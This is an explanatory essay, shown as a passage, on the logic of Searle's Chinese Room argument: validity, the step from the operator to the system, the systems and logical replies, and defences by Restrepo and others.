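# Does the Chinese Room argument's conclusion follow from its premises?

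## The Chinese Room and what it means for a conclusion to follow

The Chinese Room is an argument in the philosophy of mind against the view that a computer could understand a language just by running the right program. The philosopher John Searle published it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). It rests on a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a set of rules. Searle concluded that no program is enough by itself to produce understanding. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with 27 comments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, and the dispute has continued ever since.

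Searle (1932–2025) taught at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1959 to 2019, according to Daily Nous' *John Searle (1932-2025)*. He wrote about language and mind in books such as *Speech Acts* (1969) and *Intentionality* (1983).

### The story

Searle had in mind the programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale were writing to answer questions about short stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a representation of the sort of thing people know about restaurants. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle took as his example the program SAM, short for Script Applier Mechanism.

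Did SAM understand the stories? Searle's way of testing a theory of mind was to ask what it would be like if his own mind worked on the principles that the theory lays down. So he imagined running a program like Schank's himself, by hand. He is alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and isn't even sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or from meaningless squiggles. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese symbols:

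- The first batch comes with no instructions.
- With the second batch come rules, in English, for correlating its symbols with those of the first.
- With the third batch come more English rules. These tell him how to correlate its symbols with the first two batches, and which shapes to hand back in response to which shapes.

The rules identify symbols by their shapes alone, which is all Searle means by calling the symbols "formal". The rules don't translate the symbols for him. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, or that they call the symbols he hands back answers and the English rules the program.

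Retellings tend to leave out that the same people also give Searle stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. In time he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. His English answers are just as good, since he is a native speaker. This allows a comparison within one person, who from his own point of view understands the English stories completely and the Chinese stories not at all.

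Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, retells the story with a man named Joe Soap, who carries out by hand every bit operation that an electronic computer would perform in running the program. Copeland also corrects the common misreading that the rule book is a giant table pairing each possible question with an answer. SAM did not work that way, and Searle allowed the program to be of any kind. The misreading makes the argument look weaker than it is, because hardly anybody thinks that a lookup table understands Chinese.

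Here, "the operator" means the person in the room who follows the program by hand, though writers on the argument have used several names. "The system" means the operator together with the rule book, the stored Chinese symbols, the scratch paper and the slots through which messages pass in and out.

Searle finds it obvious that he, as the room's operator, does not understand a word of the Chinese stories. He concludes that Schank's computer understands nothing either, since it has nothing that he lacks in the room. Because the thought experiment does not use the details of Schank's work, he extends the conclusion to every other program, including Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA and Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, two well-known language programs of the period.

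### Strong AI and weak AI

Searle attacks the view he calls "Strong AI", which holds, in his words, that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". On this view, a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states. Searle does not object to weak AI, the more modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind because they let psychologists state and test hypotheses more precisely.

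Searle's definition of Strong AI also includes the claim that such programs explain how humans understand. He is more cautious about this claim, saying the room suggests but doesn't demonstrate that programs have nothing to do with his understanding of English. He is firm that running a program is never sufficient for understanding, which is the conclusion at issue here. Later writers have stated Strong AI in several ways, and the differences affect what would refute it.

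Searle concludes that nothing could think solely because it runs the right program. This conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it allows that a machine could think. He says that brains are machines and that they think, and he leaves open whether an artefact built on different chemistry could think too.

At least some AI researchers seem to have held this view. Searle says in a note that he is not attributing it to Schank himself, but he may have been too cautious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1978 paper in which Schank attributes understanding to his group's computer in the title and to the program in the text. Searle cites Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, who wrote in 1963 that the kind of cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as the human kind.

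### Clear cases of understanding

Searle says his argument needs only clear cases where "understand" literally applies and clear cases where it doesn't. He says he understands stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese, while his car and his adding machine understand nothing. Before he published, critics had told him that understanding comes in degrees and in kinds, and that whether someone understands something is sometimes more a matter of decision than of fact. He agreed with all of this but thought it irrelevant to his argument.

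People say that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature, or that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Searle takes this as metaphor. People naturally describe tools in terms that fit their users, because tools serve human purposes. He says there would be nothing worth discussing if defenders of Strong AI meant only that computers understand in the way doors do. In his view, the programmed computer has no understanding of a story at all, not even the partial kind he has of German.

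Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument*, doubts that the room is such a clear case, and asks why the controversy has lasted so long if it is. He recalls learning multiplication tables by rote as a child and feeling that he understood multiplication better as he used them to solve problems. Perhaps an operator who had memorised the rules would gradually come to understand in a similar way. The comparison is strained, as Damper partly admits, since the child had a teacher and knew what the exercise was for, while the operator doesn't know that the symbols are questions. The length of the controversy also isn't evidence that the case is unclear. Some critics do claim that the operator understands, but in many of the best-known replies, critics accept that the operator doesn't and dispute the next step in the argument.

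The appeal to clear cases covers the operator, a human who knows no Chinese, and the adding machine. But a room that answers questions as well as a native speaker closely resembles neither. Searle can't simply count the room among the things that plainly don't understand, because the argument is meant to show that it doesn't understand.

### Valid, sound, and begging the question

What it takes for an argument to show something is a matter on which logicians have a settled vocabulary.

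An argument is *valid* when its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. "Every shop on this street closes on Sundays, and the bakery is on this street, so the bakery closes on Sundays" is valid. If the bakery in fact opens on Sundays, one of the premises is false, but the argument is still valid because validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are actually true.

An argument is *sound* when it is valid and all its premises are true, as in "Lisbon is in Portugal, and Portugal is in Europe, so Lisbon is in Europe."

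People rarely state every premise they rely on. "Anna works at the hospital, so Anna can drive" is invalid as it stands, but it becomes valid if we add "Everyone who works at the hospital can drive". An unstated premise that an argument needs to be valid is a *bridging premise*. Stating it makes the argument valid, but somebody then has to defend it, which probably can't be done for the premise about hospital workers.

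An argument *begs the question* when it assumes what is in dispute, as in "You can trust this witness, because she says that she never lies." This is a different fault from invalidity. An argument that includes its conclusion among its premises is valid, but it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that conclusion.

An invalid argument can have a true conclusion. "Some birds can't fly, and penguins are birds, so penguins can't fly" has true premises and a true conclusion, but it is still a bad argument, because the same reasoning would lead to the conclusion that sparrows can't fly. Showing that an argument is invalid shows that it doesn't prove its conclusion, but leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

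Copeland's position depends on this distinction. He holds that the Chinese Room argument, as Searle first gave it, is invalid because a premise about the operator does not entail a conclusion about the system. Yet he agrees with Searle that Schank's program SAM understood nothing, so someone can reject the argument's logic without believing in Strong AI.

Other philosophers have called the argument valid, but this mostly doesn't contradict Copeland. Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, writes the argument out in nine numbered lines. The first six describe the room. The seventh says that if all of that is jointly possible, then handling symbols by formal rules is not sufficient for having mental content. The eighth says that it is jointly possible, and the ninth draws the conclusion. Shaffer says that this argument appears obviously valid, and it does, because the seventh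 line links the description of the room to the conclusion. He then argues that the seventh line is false. Shaffer disputes a premise where Copeland finds a gap in the reasoning, because Shaffer's list of premises includes the conditional that would fill that gap and Copeland's does not.

The same device can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion". A defender of Searle who is told that the argument is invalid can always repair it this way. But the added premise has to be true, and it has to be one that someone still undecided about Strong AI could have some reason to accept.

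Both sides have been accused of failing that last condition. Searle's critics often answer him with the systems reply, which holds that the system understands Chinese even though the operator doesn't. Searle objects that they insist on this without argument, and Copeland, who rejects Searle's reasoning, agrees that the reply begs the question. Shaffer makes a similar complaint about Searle. If Searle merely asserted that formal rules can never suffice for meaning, he would be restating his conclusion.

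### What might do the understanding

In 1948 Alan Turing described what he called a paper machine, a set of instructions in ordinary language for a person to carry out by hand. His example played chess. The person following the instructions need not know the game, or even that the marks on the paper stand for chess moves. If the moves are good, who or what has played well? The person has not played chess in any sense they would recognise, yet it seems odd to say that no chess took place.

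The room raises the same difficulty about understanding, and several candidates are available:

- The operator is the person who follows the rules.
- The program is the set of rules itself. Damper reports that his students found it especially persuasive to locate the intelligence in the manual, since a knowledgeable engineer had compiled it.
- The computer is whatever runs the program. Searle says that in the room he himself is the computer. Others, such as the philosopher Georges Rey, compare the operator only to a computer's central processing unit, the component that executes instructions, and in that case the computer is something larger than the operator.
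- The system is the operator with the rule book, stored symbols, scratch paper and slots.
- A virtual person is a supposed subject that the running program brings into being, distinct from the operator and from the machine, somewhat as a character in a video game is distinct from the console.

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy made an early suggestion close to the idea of a virtual person. He used the name Mr. Hyde for a person who carries out the Chinese conversation in his head, and Dr. Jekyll for the process the person carries out. McCarthy wrote that everyone will agree that Mr. Hyde does not understand Chinese. He contended that Dr. Jekyll does, provided the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

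Listing a candidate does not imply that it understands anything, and someone may agree with Searle that none of the five does. But "there is no understanding in the room" is a claim about all five, while "the operator does not understand" is about only one. Searle moves between the two claims. He says that he understands nothing of the Chinese, and a few lines later he writes that "the computer and the program are functioning, and there is no understanding".

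The operator in the Chinese Room runs the program without understanding Chinese. Does it follow that nothing could understand Chinese simply through the running of that program? If it does not follow from this alone, would adding some true premise make it follow?

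## From "he does not understand" to "nothing understands"

The philosopher David Cole agrees with Searle about the operator and about the computer, and still thinks that the argument fails. The criticism he published in 1991 depends on keeping three claims apart:

1. The operator does not understand Chinese.
2. A computer running the program does not understand Chinese.
3. Programming a computer cannot produce an understanding of Chinese.

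Cole accepts (1) and (2) but rejects (3). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that if running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, the one who understands is a person distinct from both the operator and the machine. Whether or not such a person could exist, (3) doesn't follow from (1) and (2), because (1) and (2) each deny that one particular thing understands, while (3) denies that running a program produces any understanding, no matter whose.

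Searle often puts his conclusion by saying that a program is not sufficient for understanding. There are two quite different claims he might be denying:

- Whatever runs the program understands Chinese.
- Whenever the program runs, something understands Chinese.

If the operator counts as running the program, he refutes the claim that whatever runs it understands, because one exception is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the argument this way: Strong AI says that any system, human or otherwise, that runs the right program thereby comes to understand Chinese; Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese; so Strong AI is false. That argument is valid, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that whenever the program runs, something understands. People who hold only the weaker claim can accept that the operator doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle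 must also refute that claim to establish (3).

### The step in symbols

Write U(x) for "x understands Chinese through the running of the program". The qualification matters, because the people outside the room who write the questions understand Chinese already, and nobody thinks that they are evidence for Strong AI. Let *o* be the operator and *s* the system. The premise is then

¬U(o)

which says that the operator does not understand, and the conclusion is

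¬∃x U(x)

which says that there is no x that understands.

Logicians show that a form of argument is invalid by describing a countermodel, an imaginary world in which the premise is true and the conclusion false. Here the world only has to contain two things, *o* (the operator) and *s*, where U ("understands") is true of *s* but not of *o*. The premise is true because the operator does not understand, and the conclusion is false because *s* does.

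A counterexample to this step must include something besides the operator, because if he were the only thing in existence and he didn't understand, nothing would. The step therefore becomes valid if we add the premise that only the operator could be doing the understanding, though that premise would need its own defence. The reverse step, from "nothing understands" to "the operator does not understand", is valid as it stands.

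The countermodel shows only that "the operator does not understand" is consistent with something else understanding. It need not describe how the room might really be. Someone who is certain that no arrangement of people and paper could understand anything can therefore accept the countermodel, and then say what does rule out an understander other than the operator.

### Copeland's version

Copeland makes the same objection to a more modest conclusion, about the system alone. In his view, the usual way of telling the story neglects one of its two main characters, the system. Someone asks Joe Soap, the operator, whether working with the symbols has enabled him to understand the questions, and he says no. But Joe is only one component of the system that produces the answers, and the dispute is about whether the whole system understands. Asking the system wouldn't settle the dispute either,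 because it would reply in excellent Chinese that it understands, and the two sides disagree about whether to believe such replies.

Put as briefly as possible, the argument that Copeland finds in Searle is this:

- Premise: however much Joe manipulates the symbols, Joe does not come to understand the Chinese.
- Conclusion: however much Joe manipulates the symbols, the system does not come to understand the Chinese.

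In symbols, this inference goes from ¬U(o) to ¬U(s), and the two-object world is a countermodel here as well. "Nothing understands" is a stronger conclusion, because it entails that the system doesn't understand. A premise too weak to show that the system doesn't understand is therefore also too weak to show that nothing does.

Copeland then parodies the argument by reasoning that because Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, the company he works for has never done so either. In a later version, from a 2002 essay that Damper discusses, the operator, Clerk, has no taxable assets in Japan, so the organisation Clerk belongs to has none there either. Neither inference is valid, since a company can sell pyjamas to Korea and employ a cleaner who has nothing to do with those sales.

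### The systems reply and the logical reply

This sounds like the systems reply, the best-known answer to Searle, which people at Berkeley gave him before he published the argument. As Searle reports it, the man in the room doesn't understand the story, but he is "merely part of a whole system", and the system does understand it.

According to the reply, the system understands, and Searle asks what grounds there could be for saying so. As far as he can tell, the only grounds are that the system has a suitable program and answers questions correctly. In other words, it passes the Turing test, under which a computer counts as intelligent if it can pass for a human in written conversation. But Searle designed the room to cast doubt on whether passing that test is enough for understanding. Anyone who relies on the test to show that the system understands has assumed the point in dispute.

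Copeland agrees with this complaint but thinks it doesn't apply to his own objection, which he came to call the logical reply. He argues that the operator's failure to understand does not entail the system's failure to understand. He makes no claim about whether the system understands, so he doesn't need evidence that it does.

Someone who thinks that a system understands nothing, as Copeland thinks of Schank's program, can therefore give the logical reply but not the systems reply. Even Searle could give the logical reply if he thought he had another reason for his conclusion.

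The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy blurs this difference. It lists Copeland among the people who made the systems reply, and says that he appears to endorse it when he discusses the "Chinese gym". In this variant, Searle replaces the lone operator with a hall full of English speakers who together simulate an artificial neural network. Yet in the passage that the encyclopedia quotes, Copeland makes only the logical reply, that there is "no entailment" from the players' not understanding Chinese to the whole simulation's not understanding it.

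### Damper's two objections

Damper thinks the comparison with Clerk is clearly fallacious. He argues that an organisation can have taxable assets because company law creates it to act as a proxy for an individual, and that nothing like this has happened in the Chinese room. He is right about firms, and much the same point applies to the pyjamas example, since a company sells things only in the sense that certain employees' acts count as its own.

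But this does little to help Searle. When someone claims that an argument is good because of its form, a parody needs only the same form, a true premise and a false conclusion. Here is one that doesn't involve company law: the spark plug weighs less than a kilogram, so the car weighs less than a kilogram.

Searle's defenders have a better objection. They can say that the step from the operator to the system was never meant to work for pyjamas or spark plugs, but works for understanding because of something special to understanding. A parody shows that an inference's form does not make it good, but the inference may still be good because of what it is about. For example, "This ball is red, so it is coloured" is good reasoning and "This ball is red, so it is heavy" is not, even though both have the same form, going from one property of a thing to another.

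That answer is fair but incomplete. The inference about the ball relies on the principle that whatever is red is coloured, which nobody who knows the words will doubt. The defender has to state the corresponding principle about understanding. Once stated, it is a bridging premise like any other, and people can ask whether it is true.

The defender also shouldn't claim that the argument is valid because a program can't possibly produce understanding. If that were so, the conclusion could not be false, and the argument would count as valid whatever its premise was. "Grass is green, so no program can produce understanding" would be valid for the same reason, and the premise about the man in the room would make no difference to the argument's validity.

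Damper's other objection is that the logical reply is not really separate from the systems reply. If we take the systems reply to be only the claim that understanding *could* reside in the system as a whole, it covers everything Copeland wants to say. Damper thinks Copeland has made the two look different by reading the systems reply too narrowly.

Whether this is right depends on what "could" means. It might mean that the premise doesn't rule out that the system understands. This is Copeland's point, and he and Damper then disagree only about what to call it. Or it might mean that a system of this kind is really capable of understanding, which is a substantial claim about minds that Copeland doesn't need. A dualist who believes that only souls understand anything could still agree that you can't prove this by asking the operator whether he knows Chinese.

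The wording Searle reported was that the system *does* understand, so Copeland did not invent the narrow reading. The distinction matters because Searle's charge of begging the question is a good one against somebody who asserts that the system understands, but has no force against somebody who merely asks how Searle knows that it doesn't.

### When reasoning from parts to wholes is safe

Copeland calls the mistake the part-whole fallacy, though it is more often called the fallacy of composition. Reasoning from parts to wholes sometimes works. If every brick in a wall is red, the wall is red, but a wall made of light bricks may still be far too heavy to lift.

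The Fallacy Files' *Composition* describes a pattern of argument that infers that an object has a property because all its parts have it. The human body consists of cells that are invisible to the naked eye, but the body isn't invisible. The inference does work for visibility, since an object is visible if all its parts are.

Searle's premise alone doesn't fit this pattern because it is about only one part of the system, and one red brick doesn't make a wall red. We can fix this by adding that the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper don't understand Chinese either, which nobody disputes. Then no part of the system understands Chinese, and the remaining question is whether this lack of understanding carries over to the whole, as redness does, or doesn't, like lightness.

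*The fallacies of Composition and Division Revisited* connects the answer to two distinctions among properties. The first is between relative and absolute properties. "Light" is relative because it depends on a standard of comparison, and a weight that is light for a brick would be extremely light for a wall. The second is between properties that depend on structure and properties that don't. "Rectangular" isn't relative in the way that "light" is, but it does depend on how the parts fit together, so a builder can make a round tower out of rectangular bricks. Redness depends on neither a standard nor an arrangement, at least for everyday purposes, so red bricks make a red wall or a red heap.

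Understanding a language seems to depend heavily on structure. If someone reconnected all the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain at random, the speaker would no longer understand Chinese. No single neuron understands a language, but people, whose brains consist of neurons, do. Human understanding, the one case everybody accepts, is therefore a counterexample to the general rule that a whole can't understand if none of its parts does.

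A defender might answer that a neuron is a poor match for the operator, because the operator is a conscious person who can tell us that he doesn't understand, and a neuron is not. Cole addressed this objection in a 1984 thought experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious and fully aware of what it was doing, such as firing and releasing neurotransmitters onto its neighbours. He argued that these neurons would find it implausible that their activity produced someone who understood English, and that they would be mistaken. Even if every neuron thought in Chinese and knew no English, Cole himself might speak English and no Chinese.

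The example shows that a component can be conscious, attentive and honest about what it doesn't understand, and its report can still be poor evidence about whether the whole understands. It doesn't show that the Chinese room understands anything, because we have independent reasons to think that English speakers understand English, and no such reasons about the room. Margaret Boden made a related criticism of the argument in 1988. She argued that the story has us look at things from the position of whoever carries out the program, so it is not surprising that we miss the larger picture.

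Whether a whole can have what its parts lack also depends on the verb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Anatoly Mickevich's 1961 story "The Game", in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium. For four hours, each does small calculations on binary numbers received from someone nearby and passes on the result. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. It is natural to say that the stadium translated the sentence, although no student did, but much less natural to say that the stadium understood it. Mickevich's hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking. He may be right, but the students' ignorance doesn't prove it.

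Leibniz reasoned in a similar way in the *Monadology*. He asked his readers to imagine a thinking machine enlarged until they could walk around inside it as if it were a mill. They would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. He concluded that perception must belong to simple substances and not to anything made of parts. His view is consistent, but the argument applies just as well to an enlarged brain. Searle can't use it, because he holds that brains are machines and that they think. Any principle he uses to get from the parts of the room to the whole room must not also imply that brains can't think.

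### Was this ever Searle's argument?

Critics made this kind of complaint within a few years of the argument's publication. In 1980, McCarthy distinguished the person who carries out a process from the process itself, and allowed that only the process might understand. Cole wrote in 1984, according to Damper, that "a fallacy of composition is at work here", and thought this mistake likely whenever someone takes the perspective of a component. In 1988, Boden called the error a category mistake, because people, not their brains, understand English.

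Stevan Harnad disagreed with Cole, writing in 1989 that the argument "looks valid" on the face of it and certainly works against the systems reply. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Harnad framed the issue as whether the program itself can be said to understand. That is a narrower question than whether anything understands, so he and Cole partly disagree about what the argument is supposed to conclude. Writers of the period seldom set out the steps in enough detail to make this clear. As late as 2009, Shaffer found it notable how little anyone had said about the argument's detailed logic.

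Searle's most direct answer to the charge came in an exchange of letters with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which The New York Review of Books printed in June 1982. Searle had said it would be implausible to insist that he digests pizza but his stomach and digestive tract don't, and he thought it equally implausible to deny that his brain understands English. Dennett replied that "digest" was a convenient choice of verb, and asked whether Searle's stomach *eats* pizza and which part of him *enjoys* it. He called looking for the part of a person that enjoys pizza a fool's errand. He thought people make the same error in the opposite direction when they deny that a large system understands Chinese because none of its subsystems does.

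Searle replied in The New York Review of Books that this "is not and has never been my argument". He called the distinction between the levels of system and subsystem "quite valid" but said it was irrelevant, because neither the operator nor the system can give the Chinese symbols a meaning. The operator has symbols and rules for handling them, but nothing that connects the symbols with hamburgers or restaurants. According to Searle, the system has no such connection either, and wouldn't gain one even if it were as big as the Library of Congress.

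The rest of Searle's letter supports him to some extent. He says that mental states are features of the brain at a higher level than the single neuron, just as liquidity is a feature of water at a higher level than the molecule, since no molecule of water is liquid. Someone who explains the mind this way can hardly believe that wholes always lack what their parts lack. But if the argument depends on the claim about attaching meaning, that claim needs its own defence, and the operator's ignorance mainly makes it vivid.

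When Searle first moves from himself to Schank's computer in the original paper, he says that the computer understands nothing because it "has nothing more than I have in the case where I understand nothing". He doesn't appeal to parts and wholes there. Dennett had some excuse for his reading, though, because Searle also ridicules the idea that a person who doesn't understand Chinese might form, together with "bits of paper", something that does. This sounds very much like judging a whole by its unimpressive parts.

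Copeland's two-line version leaves out this premise, although his own telling of the story includes something close to it, since Joe does by hand everything a computer would do in running the program. His objection defeats any argument that relies only on the operator's ignorance. But Searle also claimed that the computer is no better off than the operator, and the argument has to include that claim before anyone can say whether the conclusion follows.

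## From the operator to the computer

Searle's defenders can put the parity claim aside for a moment and fall back on the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which has no gap in its logic. Its three lines are:

1. If Strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that brings any computing system running it to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese by doing so.
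3. Therefore Strong AI is false.

Searle's single counterexample refutes the claim that everything that runs the program understands Chinese. This reasoning doesn't infer anything about a whole from one of its parts, so it doesn't commit the part-whole fallacy.

The first premise says that *some* program has this effect on everything that runs it. If Searle runs one program without understanding Chinese, he rules out that program but leaves the others untested. To refute the premise, he must be able to run any program anybody proposes and still not understand Chinese.

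Write R(x, p) for "x runs program p", and U(x), as before, for "x understands Chinese through the running of the program". Strong AI then says

∃p ∀x (R(x, p) → U(x))

and to deny it is to say

∀p ∃x (R(x, p) ∧ ¬U(x))

which means that every program has at least one runner who doesn't understand. Searle offers himself as that runner every time. Nobody has ever sat in such a room, so the "could" in the second premise matters too, and Strong AI has to cover every system that might run the program as well as those that do.

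### Can one person run every program?

Searle says that as operator he can have "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing. He generalizes from one program to all programs, much as a geometry proof about one triangle can establish a result about all triangles if it uses nothing peculiar to that triangle. The room story uses nothing peculiar to Schank's program, but it does assume that a person with a rule book can run any program proposed.

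Harnad (1989), in *Minds, Machines and Searle*, thinks Searle takes too much for granted in supposing that a program could fool native speakers, since nobody had written one that did. A tester could ask about the other party's past, hopes and fears, and Harnad doubts that matching symbols would be enough to answer. The system might also need something like senses and movement. In his thermostat example, a computer could decide when to turn on the furnace, but it couldn't replace the thermometer or the furnace itself, and neither could a man with a rule book. This limits what Searle can conclude about robots, but it does little to help Strong AI, because a machine that needs a thermometer depends on more than its program.

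The operator might be unable to run some other programs even though they need no equipment of this kind. Sprevak (2007), in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, argues that the room can't run every program, and that Searle is wrong to think the Church-Turing thesis guarantees that it can. The thesis is, roughly, that a Turing machine, the simple idealised computer Alan Turing described in 1936, can calculate anything a person can calculate by following a fixed procedure.

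The objection can be illustrated with arithmetic. One person works out 17 times 6 by adding six 17s, while another multiplies 10 by 6 and 7 by 6 and adds the results. Both get 102, but they follow different procedures. The Church-Turing thesis is about which answers a machine can reach, and two machines can reach the same answers without running the same program. If a program requires a thousand things to happen at the same moment, an operator working alone could do them one after another and hand out the same Chinese sentences, but he would arguably be running a different program.

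Filipovic notes in *Chinese room and program identity* (2017) that Sprevak is an unusual critic because he agrees with Searle that there is no understanding in the room. He thinks this is consistent with the claim that understanding consists in running a program, since the room might never have run the right one.

How much this damages the argument depends on what makes two programs the same. If giving the same answers were enough, the operator could run any program, but a giant table of questions and answers would then count as the same program as SAM, which hardly anyone would accept. If the steps and their timing also count, there may be programs that no single person can run. A patient person could still run SAM, though, by going through it step by step as the computer did. So Sprevak's objection protects Strong AI only if the program that matters for understanding is one that a lone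 operator can't run, and anyone who relies on the objection should have some reason to think that it is one.

### What the exception refutes

Suppose the operator can run any program without ever coming to understand Chinese. His ignorance still has different implications for the two theses that Searle might be denying.

| Thesis | In symbols | What follows from the operator's not understanding |
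|---|---|---|
| Whatever runs the program understands Chinese | ∃p ∀x (R(x, p) → U(x)) | The thesis is false |
| Running the program brings about understanding in something | ∃p ∀x (R(x, p) → ∃y U(y)) | Nothing, because the one that understands need not be the one that runs the program |

Searle has a good case that his opponents held the thesis in the first row. He defined Strong AI in 1980 as the view that computers given the right programs understand, and Newell and Simon, whom he quotes, also made their claim about computers. In the *Scientific American* article *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) says more explicitly that, according to Strong AI, "any system whatsoever" must have thoughts and feelings if it runs the right program with the right inputs and outputs, even if its parts are beer cans or toilet paper. He adds that Strong AI is the view that such a system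 must be thinking, not merely that it might be, because there is nothing more to thinking than running the program. Since this view covers any system that runs the program, the operator is a fair test of it.

Searle did not invent the view he attacks. The philosopher David Chalmers, who is no ally of Searle's, has defended a thesis of very similar form, that there is a class of automata (idealised computing machines) such that anything that implements one of them has the mental property in question.

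But other defenders of AI were less clear about what was supposed to understand. Schank wrote of a computer that understands in his title and of a program that understands in his text. McCarthy's Dr. Jekyll was a process, distinct from the person carrying it out. Hauser (1997) observes in *Searle's Chinese Box* that Searle's descriptions of his target vary too. In the 1990 article, Searle says that people often sum up Strong AI by comparing the mind to a program and the brain to the hardware. The operator in the room takes the place of the hardware. Someone who took the comparison seriously would expect the mind to go with the program, and so wouldn't be surprised if the operator understood no Chinese.

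Harnad was also asking about the program when he judged that the argument looks valid. He reasons that Searle obviously wouldn't understand Chinese while carrying out the simulation, so the simulation couldn't have understood it either. But the operator is separate from the program he runs, and could leave the room without it. To conclude from his ignorance that the program doesn't understand Chinese, we must also assume that a program can't understand anything unless whatever runs it does. McCarthy, for one, rejected that assumption.

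Harnad also argues against the systems reply by asking how the symbols, the chalk and blackboard, and the walls of the room could "collectively" understand if Searle doesn't. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who claims that the system understands, but it doesn't show that the operator's ignorance rules that out, because failing to see how something could be true doesn't entail that it's false.

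The thesis in the second row of the table has its own weakness, since it doesn't say what is supposed to understand. Olson (2019) argues in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence* that there can't be thought without a being that thinks, so if programming a computer could produce thought, there must be some being that it would make intelligent. That being might be the computer, a part of the computer, the program or something else. Olson finds that hardly anyone has discussed this, and that a satisfying answer is hard to find. A defender of AI who says that "something understands" must therefore eventually say what it is. But the lack of an answer so far doesn't refute the thesis, and the operator's report that he knows no Chinese rules out only the operator himself.

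So the three-line argument refutes the strong thesis that Searle describes, but not the weaker one. Cole, who wrote both the 1991 criticism and the encyclopedia's entry, describes the weaker thesis in the entry as the claim that a running computer "creates understanding" of Chinese, possibly in a virtual person. He considers this an equally strong claim for AI, which is understandable, because few people would be disappointed by a machine that created a Chinese speaker, even if the speaker wasn't strictly the machine.

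### Is it the operator who runs the program?

The operator's lack of understanding doesn't refute even the strong thesis if the operator isn't really what runs the program. Georges Rey compares the operator to a computer's central processing unit. A computer also includes the memory that holds the program and data, so if the strong thesis is about computers, a processor that understands nothing is not a counterexample. Chalmers can hold his thesis for a similar reason, since he regards the operator as a mere "demon" who keeps the process going and whose own state of mind is irrelevant.

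Restrepo (2012), in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room. Part 1*, gives probably the most thorough defence of Searle on this point. He imagines a lawyer who admits that his client shot someone, but argues that the murderer was the system of client and gun, and that nothing follows about the client, who sits empty-handed before the jury. No jury would accept this argument. Restrepo says that a person who computes with paper and pencil is the one who computes, just as a person who kills with a gun is the one who kills and a cook who uses a recipe is the one who cooks.

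The history of the word "computer" supports him. When Turing wrote his 1936 paper, a computer was a clerk who did calculations by a fixed method for a business or a government office, and Turing modelled his imaginary machines on these clerks. In 1950 he described a human computer who follows rules that might come in a book and who has an unlimited supply of paper. This is very nearly the Chinese Room. Restrepo remarks that an employer could have used the systems reply to avoid paying wages, by arguing that the calculations were done by the clerk *plus* the office stationery. He also cites Copeland's own 1996 paper on the nature of computation against him. It held that to compute is to execute an algorithm, which is exactly what the operator does.

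Restrepo also answers the comparisons with companies. A large company may do something that no single employee does, but the room has only one person in it. If a company with a single member ships nuclear material to North Korea, that person has shipped it. This reply works for shipping and most other things people do, but not for everything, since a company with one owner can owe a debt that the owner doesn't owe.

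Restrepo objects to Rey's comparison by pointing out that plugging an external hard drive into a computer doesn't produce a second computer. The files now belong to the original computer. He also imagines moving the parts of a man's brain that handle English into a tall hat, with all the connections intact. The man would still be the one who understands English, although part of what he needs for it would be outside his skull. Restrepo thinks the rule book and baskets are like the hard drive and the hat because they are outside the operator, but the operator is still the one who uses them.

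These examples make it hard to deny that the operator runs the program in an ordinary sense of "runs", but the argument may need a different sense. A program goes through a long series of states, and in the room most of those states exist on paper. If the scratch paper were destroyed, the calculation would be lost even if the operator were unharmed. So in another sense, whatever has all of the program's states runs it, and that is the system, not the operator alone. The hat example shows that a person can understand something with the help of parts outside the skull. It doesn't show that whenever a person works with outside parts, any resulting understanding must be that person's, so it doesn't settle which sense of "runs" the argument needs.

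The first premise of the three-line argument is that whatever *runs* the program understands, and the second is that Searle could *run* it. If "run" means "carry out the instructions" in both premises, the argument is valid, but a follower of Rey will say that the first premise misstates Strong AI. If it means "have all the program's states" in both, the argument is also valid, but the second premise is false of the operator in the room. If the meaning changes between the premises, the argument equivocates and is invalid.

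Searle is entitled to choose the meaning on which the operator runs the program, because some defenders of AI said that anything at all would do. Restrepo agrees, so he thinks the argument is valid. He still rejects it because he thinks the operator does understand Chinese.

### What the computer has and the man lacks

The three-line version reaches "Strong AI is false" without mentioning electronic computers. To draw a conclusion about them too, Searle needed the parity premise that a computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that the operator lacks. Without it, the step from the man to the machine would be like arguing that geese can't fly because a man who copied all their movements stayed on the ground. That argument fails because geese have something the man lacks.

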